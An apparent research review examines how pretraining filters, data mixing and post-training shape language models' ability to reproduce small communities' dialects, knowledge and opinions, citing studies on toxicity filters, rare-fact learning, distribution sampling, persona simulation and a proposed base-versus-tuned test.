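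The rules about form are more likely to remove forum pages. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages that were very short or very long, had too many symbols or repeated themselves. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied similar rules one at a time to a sample of Common Crawl. A limit on repetition kept 45 per cent of the tokens, and a rule requiring at least two occurrences of common English words, such as "the" and "with", kept 50 per cent. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that document-level rules for a German corpus removed 77 per cent of the pages that reached them, while a profanity filter removed less than 1 per cent.

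These rules mainly target spam and broken pages, but a forum thread can look similar, with its one-line replies, emoticons, repeated signatures and quoted posts. The published figures do not show how many of the rejected pages were real conversations.

**Language filters** use a classifier to guess the language of each page. About 80 per cent of the paragraphs in the hacking forum were in Russian, so an English-only corpus would lose most of the forum even if it were public. Filters can also remove text that mixes languages. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a corpus that keeps a document only if at least 70 per cent of its tokens are in Pashto script, which excludes text alternating between Pashto and a language in another script. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language identification is unreliable for minority dialects,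 so a filter can reject them by mistake.

**Quality filters** compare each page with examples of text that the developers consider good. Early filters often used Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The same survey cites Gururangan and colleagues (2022), who found that filters trained on these sources favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. It also cites *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024), which used website owners' descriptions of themselves to find out whose pages the filters exclude.

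Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, trained their classifier on different examples: explanations from a Reddit forum, two sets of artificial conversations or instructions for assistants, and a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The classifier therefore probably gives higher scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answers. If so, the move towards an assistant's style begins when developers choose the pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues limited the effect by sorting pages into 24 broad topics and ranking each page only against others on its topic. A page of in-group banter about football would still be ranked against clear explanations of the rules.

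Some filters instead remove text that is very improbable under a simple statistical model. *The Common Pile* used one to catch errors from scanned documents. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) acknowledges that removing outliers may also remove valuable minority text, such as papers with rare terminology. These filters could also wrongly remove text with heavy slang or unconventional spelling.

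**Mixture weights** determine how often the remaining text appears in training. To choose them, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of only 30 million parameters on different mixes of topics and used them to predict which mix would do best on tests of mathematics, programming and question answering. The resulting weights strongly favoured science and software. None of the tests measured how well a model reproduced a dialect or subculture, so this method could not give more weight to text that was useful only for that.

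Quality scores affect the weights too. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of a topic's pages are left out, and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. They also note that a small source may be valuable yet have too few tokens to affect pretraining, and recommend saving such sources for midtraining, a later and shorter stage. A community's writing could benefit from this, but only if the developers knew about the writing and considered it valuable.

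### Word lists and toxicity filters

The makers of C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list removed 42 per cent of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English, compared with about 6 per cent of those labelled as white-aligned English. The list also removed harmless writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers.

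Later measurements suggest that such lists remove little of the web overall. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl by counting mentions of people who have entries in Wikidata, a public database. The C4 list flagged sentences containing 1.6 to 4.2 per cent of these mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin. Another word list and three toxicity classifiers each flagged less than 1 per cent. The two quality filters removed between 11 and 45 per cent.

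The figures for the C4 list understate its effect, because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted flagged sentences, while C4's makers removed whole pages. The list also flagged more mentions of women than of men, and the most common occupation among the Western women in text flagged for harm was pornographic actor.

Which sentences are removed also depends on the filter. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that another flagged. The quality filters were a poor substitute for either classifier. The quality filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15 per cent of all sentences but only about 10 per cent of those the other filters flagged as harmful.

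Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the C4 list had flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5 per cent of the transgender mentions and 5.7 per cent of the cisgender ones. These percentages are shares of the flagged sentences, not of all mentions. If the four filters together flagged a tenth of each group's mentions, the C4 list would remove about 7.7 per cent of all transgender mentions and 4.9 per cent of all cisgender ones.

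Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters had flagged. The filters probably make fewer mistakes than this suggests, because the researchers chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. The students also judged single sentences, whereas a developer may have to decide about a whole page.

It is hard to know how common these filters are today, because recent technical reports tend to describe their filtering vaguely or not at all, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found in a survey of 55 reports. Among the open projects, Olmo 3 blocks spam and adult sites by address. This doesn't remove a health forum just for using sexual words, but it does remove every page of a blocked site, including its members' ordinary conversations.

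### Text by a community and text about it

Most of these studies count text *about* a group, because names and identity words are easy to search for. A sentence that mentions transgender people could come from a transgender person's blog, a news report, a medical paper or a hostile post. A filter could remove a large share of such mentions mostly by removing abuse, or remove most of what the group's own members wrote without changing the number of mentions.

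Text by a group is harder to identify than text about it. Dodge and colleagues inferred authorship from dialect, which misses African American authors who write in Standard English. Lucy and colleagues relied on authors' descriptions of themselves, which excludes anonymous forums. Despite these gaps, both approaches come closer to measuring whether a community's own writing remained in the data.

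News reports and glossaries can teach a model what a subculture's words mean, but they contain few examples of members joking, arguing or leaving things unsaid among themselves. A model trained mainly on outsiders' accounts may therefore define a word correctly and still use it like an outsider. This may be one reason models given a persona from a marginal group sometimes answer as outsiders would portray that group.

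Filtering out in-group language can also make the remaining text less representative. Community members often reuse slurs for their own group as friendly terms, and Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which harm classifiers mislabeled such uses by queer writers as harmful. A filter based on such a classifier would remove the community's most distinctive posts and keep its most conventional ones.

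### How little might remain

Suppose a public forum contains 50 million tokens. If 60 per cent of the text passes the language filter, 30 million tokens remain. If half of those pass the quality filters, 15 million remain, and if the mixture weights keep 30 per cent of those, 4.5 million are left. In a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Olmo 3's, this is less than one token in a million. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04 per cent of Olmo 3's data, but that is still more than 500 times as much text as the forum would supply.

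The loss is worse if the filters remove a larger share of distinctive posts. Suppose that 5 million of the forum's 50 million tokens are in posts full of its own slang, and that these posts survive each step at half the rate of the others. Their survival rates are then 30, 25 and 15 per cent, which leaves about 56,000 tokens. Because the bias compounds over the three steps, slang posts fall from 10 per cent of the original forum to about 1.4 per cent of what reaches the model, and most of the features that made the community recognisable are lost.

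### Rare facts and document counts

A model can still learn something from a small amount of text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied how much a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the number of training documents about it. For thousands of trivia questions, they counted the documents in several open corpora that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

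BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 per cent of questions that had about ten relevant documents in the pretraining data, and more than 55 per cent of those that had about 10,000. On a second set of questions, people given the background text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly.

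In the imaginary forum, 9 per cent of the text survives filtering. A fact mentioned in ten posts would remain in about one, and a model would probably not learn it. A slang word used once every thousand tokens would still appear about 4,500 times if filters did not target it. The model might therefore learn the forum's everyday vocabulary but not its history, its well-known members or its old jokes.

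Combining corpora may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues ranked facts by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the rankings, so facts that were rare in one corpus were usually rare in the others.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn almost nothing from a dataset that makes up too small a share of its training data. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained a model of 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 25 per cent or less of the data, the model learned almost none of them in a normal training run. At 20 per cent, it had still learned almost none after a much longer run in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30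 per cent.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the total training loss most, which favours common patterns in web text over rare facts. How often each fact is repeated therefore matters more than the total amount of text. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of a set of biographies and repeated them more often, a model of 410 million parameters went from answering almost no questions about the full set to answering 37 per cent of them.

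These shares apply to very small models and hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, so they do not mean that a community needs to make up a quarter of the corpus. Gu and colleagues also warn that small test models may show no benefit from a specialised source that a larger model would learn from. This is relevant to Olmo 3's method of choosing topics, which used test models with only 30 million parameters.

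All of this evidence concerns facts. Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether document counts matter as much for other abilities. A model may need fewer examples to learn a dialect or style, because the same grammar and phrasing recur in almost every post.

### Training on toxic forum text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers keep text that they would normally remove. The researchers trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model, each on the same amount of C4 text, and added posts from a notoriously abusive board on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25 per cent.

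The base models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic prose but were also better at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal states, which were slightly more accurate on the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than on the one trained with none. An earlier study by Longpre and colleagues had found that removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

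They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of one set of prompts. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal state away from toxicity as it writes.

| Treatment of the base model | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| SFT | 39 | 38 |
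| DPO | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |

Before treatment, the model pretrained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model pretrained without it. It was less toxic after every treatment, although the difference after SFT was small. Li and colleagues argue that a model needs a clear internal representation of toxicity before post-training can suppress it precisely. With steering, the benefit was greatest at about 10 per cent 4chan data and shrank at higher proportions.

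This weakens one argument for filtering out offensive communities, since keeping their text need not make the finished model more offensive. But it does not show that the model can still write convincingly as a member of the board when asked, or recognise the board's coded terms, because Li and colleagues measured toxicity and did not test these abilities. They also used a far larger share of board text than a small community could supply. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 10 per cent would be about 600 billion tokens, while the imaginary forum contributes 4.5 million.

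### Whether larger models or better prompts can compensate

Larger models need fewer examples. In Gu and colleagues' theory, the lowest frequency at which a model of size M learns a fact is proportional to

1 / M^(1+a)

where a describes how quickly the model's loss on web text falls as its size increases. Experiments with invented biographies gave an exponent of about 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At that rate, a model ten times as large could learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues also tested real knowledge in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models again knew rarer facts, but the rate of improvement varied by family.

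Kandpal and colleagues were less hopeful about larger models. They extrapolated from the BLOOM models to estimate how large a model would need to be to answer rare questions as well as people who have the relevant text in front of them. They give a quadrillion parameters in one place and more than a quintillion in another. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because the two are so far apart and training methods have changed a great deal since 2022.

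Larger models could also make filtering less necessary. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on small samples of Common Crawl, with and without filtering. Small models did better with filtering, but in the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained long enough on the unfiltered text. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

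If developers adopted this approach, much more community writing would reach pretraining. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving all of Common Crawl unfiltered would help only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They also tested the models mainly on predicting cleaned web pages, educational text and artificial text, and a model could improve on all three without getting better at a minority dialect. Loosening filters also would not recover text that crawlers never collected.

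Developers and users can also supply the missing text in the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the models were no longer less accurate on rare facts, and they were most accurate on the rarest ones. Adding three automatically retrieved passages to the prompt also helped, especially with rare facts. A few dozen posts might give a model a community's vocabulary and tone, although a way of speaking is harder to copy from a passage than a fact is. The user would first need access to those posts, which requires an invitation if the forum is private.

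## Whether the missing range is lost or only hidden

There are three possible reasons why a tuned model never writes like a member of some small forum. The voice may be *unlearned*, because the training data included too few of the forum's posts. It may be *hidden*, if the model can write in it but doesn't by default. Or it may be *degraded*, if post-training damaged what the model learned in pretraining, so that it writes the voice badly even on request. A better prompt can bring out a hidden voice. An unlearned voice requires new text, and a degraded one requires further training or a return to the base model.

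A voice can be partly hidden and partly degraded. OLMo-2-7B, for example, used far more African American English when asked to than by default, but still much less than authentic text contains. Much of the dialect was therefore hidden, but the remaining shortfall could come from limited training data, tuning, or both.

### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

A tuned model can state a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent probability. At temperature 1, it answered A in response to all 200 requests. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. But when they asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

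To produce a 70/30 split, the model only had to give A a probability of 0.7 and leave the draw to the sampling program, without keeping count across requests. Instead, its log-odds in favour of A were 14.75, while that split requires log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A user would have to raise the temperature to about 17 to reach it, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking a model for one answer at a time, including telling it about its bias, showing it 20 examples and giving it a step-by-step method based on a random number. Averaged over five target distributions, the answers' total variation distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. The random-number method failed partly because the model's numbers weren't random. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of replies. Asking for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities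 themselves, reduced the distance to 0.03.

Other tuned models also described the distributions accurately, but some sampled from them worse than others. On the 70/30 request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave the same answer, while GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer 77 per cent of the time, close to the target.

These tests show that sampling fails, but they provide little evidence about whether knowledge survives tuning. The prompt stated the distribution, so a model can repeat "70 and 30" without having learned anything about the world.

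### How the failure grows with tuning

The sampling error rose at every stage of OLMo 2's post-training. Averaged over five distributions, the distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for about 41 per cent of the increase and DPO for 44 per cent, but Khoriaty and colleagues' diversity score for OLMo 2 fell mostly at SFT. Preference tuning may harm a model's ability to follow a stated distribution more than it harms the general variety of its answers.

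The base model had an advantage in this comparison, because Jang and colleagues gave it three worked examples and gave the tuned versions none. They removed the difference in a second experiment. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's to get the tuning update, then added a fraction α of that update back to the base model:

parameters = base + α × (tuned − base)

Every version received the same prompt, so only the parameters changed.

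| Fraction of the update (α) | Error, OLMo 2 (base to SFT) | Error, Qwen2.5 (base to Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The top row is the base model, so its result is expected. The gradual rise below it is more informative, as is the further rise when the update is larger than the one the developers applied. Additional training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens without instruction tuning. Its error was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 in the same test. The Instruct version had an error of 0.540.

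Even the base models sampled poorly from some distributions, especially those with five options. Tuning made an existing weakness much worse.

### Knowledge of public opinion

A survey is a better test of surviving knowledge, because the prompt does not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In one method, they had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and pooled the answers. This is a common form of *silicon sampling*, the use of model answers in place of human respondents. In the other, they asked the model once, with no persona, to estimate the distribution of the public's answers.

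The pooled personas were 0.46 from the human answers on average, and the single estimate was 0.22 away. Copying the personas from people who had answered each question did not help (0.48). The single estimate was also closer with three smaller open models. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's estimates were worst, they were 0.34 from the human answers, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

The personas did badly partly because their answers hardly varied. When the researchers asked five personas 20 of the questions 50 times each, 57 of the 100 pairs of persona and question produced the same answer every time. A persona with six attributes stands for many people who disagree with one another, so its answers should vary, even though a single real person would answer fairly consistently.

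*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that models estimate opinion distributions better than they sample from them. Both results show that tuned models contain more information about public opinion than appears in their individual answers. They don't show that tuning left this information intact, since Jang and colleagues did not give the survey questions to base models.

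A model may also know how many people hold a view without being able to speak for them. It could learn from a published poll that 30 per cent of Americans oppose a policy, but to argue against the policy as those people would, it needs to have learned their reasons and their way of talking. An accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that the model can still argue as they would after preference tuning.

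### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for hidden abilities in a model's internal state. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for personal advice, which people answer with comfort, practical help or a challenge. Tuned models mostly offer comfort. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state just before the model replies, to predict which approach suited each request. They treated a human adviser's approach as the right answer, counting harsh replies as constructive challenges and overindulgent ones as support.

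In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, the probe identified 75 per cent of the cases that called for a challenge, but the model's replies challenged the user in only 5 per cent of them. Across all three approaches, a probe that read only the model's representation of the input words was 60 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for the full probe. Most of the information was therefore already in the wording of the request, and the model may never have used it, so the gap is not clear evidence of hidden knowledge. Kumar and colleagues give the same warning.

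The model's replies when it gets help are better evidence. Given six attempts without guidance, the model offered at least one constructive challenge in 8 per cent of the cases that called for one. With guidance derived from the human adviser's reply, the share rose to between 22 and 23 per cent. The model can challenge people more often than it does without guidance, but even with guidance it failed in most cases.

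*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing the model's internal state in a partisan direction made the base version write partisan text. The tuned version's internal state moved just as far, but its text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that tuning disconnects partisan knowledge from the output without deleting it, though the evidence comes from one model and a small set of prompts.

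### Signs that tuning also degrades range

If tuning only hid a voice, examples of that voice in the prompt should bring it back. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, gave examples to base and tuned models from three families on more than 90 tasks. In one task, a model saw some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had to predict the next one. The tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, also with examples, the tuned models did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2.

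Tuned models can therefore still identify a task from examples. They are worse at using examples to adopt a pattern that differs from their usual output, which imitating an unfamiliar community requires.

The size of this loss of range depends on the measure. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma 3 12B predicted 42.1 per cent of answers correctly before tuning and 40.4 per cent after. But its average loss on the person's real answer rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the typical probability it gave that answer fell from 22 per cent to under 2 per cent. The tuned model's best guess was almost as accurate, but the model was far too confident in it. On this task, most of the damage came from hiding less common answers.

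There are signs that tuning degrades models as well as making them overconfident. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments, using transcripts from 208,021 participants. Base models predicted these choices better than their tuned versions in nearly every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Sharpening alone would not have changed the models' top-ranked answers, but the accuracy of those answers fell, so tuning must also have changed the ranking.

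The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Tuning does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from such experiments, became better at predicting people's behaviour, even in new tasks. Binz and colleagues tested a broad population, so their results do not show how much tuning degrades a model's ability to represent a small group.

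### Training toward one side of a disagreement

The strongest evidence of degradation comes from the one-sided training experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural dimension. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflects a person's tolerance of uncertainty. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model toward each end. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

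They measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no perspective.
- **Steerability:** how often it chose the right answer for both sides when told which side to take.
- **Recognition:** how often it could identify which answer fitted each side, without having to adopt either.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1. The last column gives results for the same models after further training on recognition questions alone. For the free-text scores, a model judge rated how far written answers followed an instruction to take a side, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement.

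| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text score, average of both sides | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One-sided training made the multiple-choice model almost impossible to steer. Steering could fail because the model refuses to give the requested answer or because it can no longer identify that answer. On most questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too, which suggests lost understanding more than refusal. Training on recognition then restored steerability and left most of the trained default in place.

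The models may not have forgotten the other side. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched the right answer to both sides, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The trained models scored only 11 per cent, which suggests that they often picked the trained side's answer whatever the question was. This habit would make them fail at both recognition and steering, even if they retained some understanding.

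The free-text results support the same conclusion. When the models were told to argue for the side they had been trained against, their score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still on the requested side of neutral. They could often argue in their own words for an answer they would no longer select from a list. Their ability to argue that side had weakened, but far less than the multiple-choice result implies.

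A repeat of the experiment with political survey questions also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steering. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent, so a loss of recognition cannot explain that fall. Dierking and colleagues do not claim that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. They also note that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so training on one may have helped with the other directly.

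The recovery took only a few training steps, as one would expect if the knowledge had survived. But the training also supplied the correct answers for both sides, so the models could have relearned the distinction.

### When hiding turns into degradation

Jang and colleagues found knowledge that survived tuning, while Dierking and colleagues found an ability that tuning nearly destroyed. The tasks explain part of the difference, since one involved estimating how a population answers and the other involved choosing an answer on behalf of one side. The amount and direction of training probably matter more. Jang and colleagues studied GPT-4o, which went through ordinary post-training with many goals, whereas the models in Dierking and colleagues' experiment were trained on hundreds of questions, three times each, with the same side always correct.

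An experiment with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini shows how hidden range can become lost range when the KL penalty is weaker. The model's default answers moved almost entirely to the side favoured by the training data at every strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty (β = 2), steerability and recognition stayed above 80 per cent, so the other side was hidden but still available. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), both fell below 25 per cent. The weak setting is within the range developers typically use, but the training data was extremely one-sided.

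With SFT, too, the models' default answers shifted before their steerability did. The models chose the trained side on nearly every question early in the first pass through the data, and their steerability kept falling after that. A model's default answers are therefore a poor guide to how much steerability it has lost.

The strength of the penalty did not predict every loss. When the researchers used RLHF, free-text steerability fell as training got longer, and the models with the weakest penalty were easier to steer than some models with stronger penalties.

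These results suggest that ordinary post-training hides much more of a deployed model's range than it destroys, though it does cause some real degradation. This conclusion is least certain for small communities, because none of these studies tested a subcultural voice. Ordinary tuning data contains little text in such voices, so it rarely trains a model against them directly. It also does little to maintain them, and a voice that the model learned from few examples might be easier to damage.

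### A test that separates the three cases

One can find out which case applies to a particular voice by comparing a base model with the tuned model made from it. The test has four conditions:

1. The base model continues a set of real examples of the voice.
2. The tuned model responds to an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention the voice.
3. The tuned model responds to a request that names or describes the voice.
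4. The tuned model receives the same examples as the base model.

People who know the community then judge the results without knowing which model wrote them. If the tuned model does well on the ordinary prompt, nothing is missing. If it does badly, the other three conditions help to explain why.

| Base model with examples | Tuned model on request | Tuned model with examples | Most likely explanation |
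|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Hidden by default |
| Good | Poor | Good | Hidden, and a description is not enough to bring it out |
| Good | Poor | Poor | Degraded |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Unlearned |
| Poor | Good | Good | Learned during post-training, or the base model failed for another reason |

Real results will usually fall between these patterns, so scores are more useful than a pass or fail. Suppose community members find 60 per cent of the base model's posts convincing. For the tuned model, the figures are 5 per cent by default, 35 per cent on request and 50 per cent with examples. A request recovers 30 points of the 55-point gap and examples recover another 15, so about four-fifths of the missing voice was hidden. The last 10 points are a rough measure of degradation.

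Examples in the prompt complicate the test because they can teach the model a new voice as well as elicit one it already has. A model might copy slang it had never seen in training. To check, the tester can remove every post containing certain terms from the examples and see whether the model still uses those terms correctly. If it does, it must have learned them in training. Jang and colleagues' results are a reason to sample many answers in each condition, since a single good answer could be the only one the model ever gives.

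A base model's failure to write a convincing post does not prove that it never learned the voice. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) compared model-written replies with real ones from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were harder to tell from people than tuned versions, but a classifier still reached at least 85 per cent accuracy on every model. Base models therefore imitate even very common kinds of writing imperfectly. A tester can also check whether the model gives the right slang word a higher probability than a wrong one in a real sentence. A model that passes has learned something about the voice, even if its own posts are unconvincing.

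Prompt format can also distort the comparison. Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats on each tuned model and kept the best result, which makes it less likely that the effect of a poor prompt will be mistaken for degradation.

The full test requires access to the base model, which many developers do not release. Binz and colleagues note that even the latest Qwen generations lack public base versions at the larger sizes. With a closed model, a tester can still try to bring out a voice with a request or examples, and success shows that the voice was only hidden. If both fail, an outside tester cannot tell whether the model lost the voice in tuning or never had it.

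## Simulating people from marginal groups

Social scientists, pollsters and companies increasingly ask language models to answer questions as people would. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* lists uses in psychology, political polling, market research and the design of social media platforms. Simulated participants are cheap and can take part in studies that would be unsuitable for real people. Simulation is especially appealing for small groups, whose members are often hard to recruit, but these are also the people whose voices are most likely to be missing from a model's pretraining data.

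### How researchers simulate a person

Researchers usually simulate people from marginal groups with a persona prompt, which describes someone and asks the model to answer as that person. The description may be only a label, as in *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), which told models to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used longer personas, of about 60 words, built from real survey records. They gave each respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in strangers and attitude to tradition. Other researchers name an online community and ask the model for a comment by one of its members, or show the model some of a person's real posts.

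The richest descriptions come from interviews. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to a model. The model predicted the participants' answers to a general survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Base and tuned models need different prompts. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gave the base models a conversation ending with the next speaker's label and stopped generation when they began another turn. It instructed the tuned models to continue as the user and write only the next message.

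Showing a model a person's real posts helps it imitate that person more than a description does. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* compared several prompts for nine open models, which wrote one-sentence replies in the style of particular social media users, and measured how accurately a classifier could tell these replies from human ones. Adding a description of the user, which GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies, had almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered it by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10.

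The improvement was mostly in style. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning between a model's reply and the user's real reply fell from 0.25 to 0.20 with the prompts that best fooled the classifier.

### Why a correct average is not enough

A simulation can get a group's average wrong, show too little variation within the group, or exaggerate the difference between that group and others. A test for one of these errors can easily miss the other two.

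Suppose 100 members of a religious minority rate a proposed law from 1 to 5. If 45 answer 1, 10 answer 3 and 45 answer 5, the average is 3. If all 100 simulated members answer 3, the average is the same, but no simulated member expresses the views of the 90 people who answered 1 or 5. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 0.90. A legislator who relied on the simulation would wrongly expect a divided community to be indifferent to the law.

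Matching the spread as well would not solve the problem. If the simulation gave a 5 to everyone who really answered 1, and a 1 to everyone who really answered 5, the average and the spread would both be correct, but the simulation would still be wrong about 90 people and about which parts of the community support the law.

An overall average can also hide exaggerated differences between groups. If two groups of equal size have actual averages of 2.9 and 3.1, and the simulation gives them 2 and 4, the overall average is still 3, but the simulated gap between the groups is ten times the real one.

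Personas are especially weak predictors of individuals' behavior. Binz and colleagues added details such as participants' age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses to their transcripts of psychology experiments. This changed the accuracy of the models' predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, in both base and tuned models.

### Groups as outsiders imagine them

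Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared models' answers with those of people speaking for their own group and people imitating a group they did not belong to. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same open-ended questions 100 times for each identity.

The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders. The table shows in how many comparisons, across all four models, the model's answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders.

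| Identity | What life is like for the group (24 comparisons) | Political questions (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 | 15 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |

In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border, treating the disability as the source of the person's political views. This resembles a wrong average because the typical answer is off, but the error is in what the persona talks about rather than in a number. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the models did not lean towards outsiders in this way.

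Wang and colleagues blame the training data, because people seldom state their identity when they write, and outsiders write much of the text that names a group. This would also explain the result for White people, who rarely remark on their own race. In a further test that supports this explanation, replacing the label "Black man" in the prompt with a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, usually moved the answers closer to those of Black participants.

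### Too little variation within a group

In the same experiment, the models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three. Asked about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. One human participant described using both "he" and "they", a complication the models missed. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its answers incoherent, yet they were still less varied than the human ones on three of the four measures.

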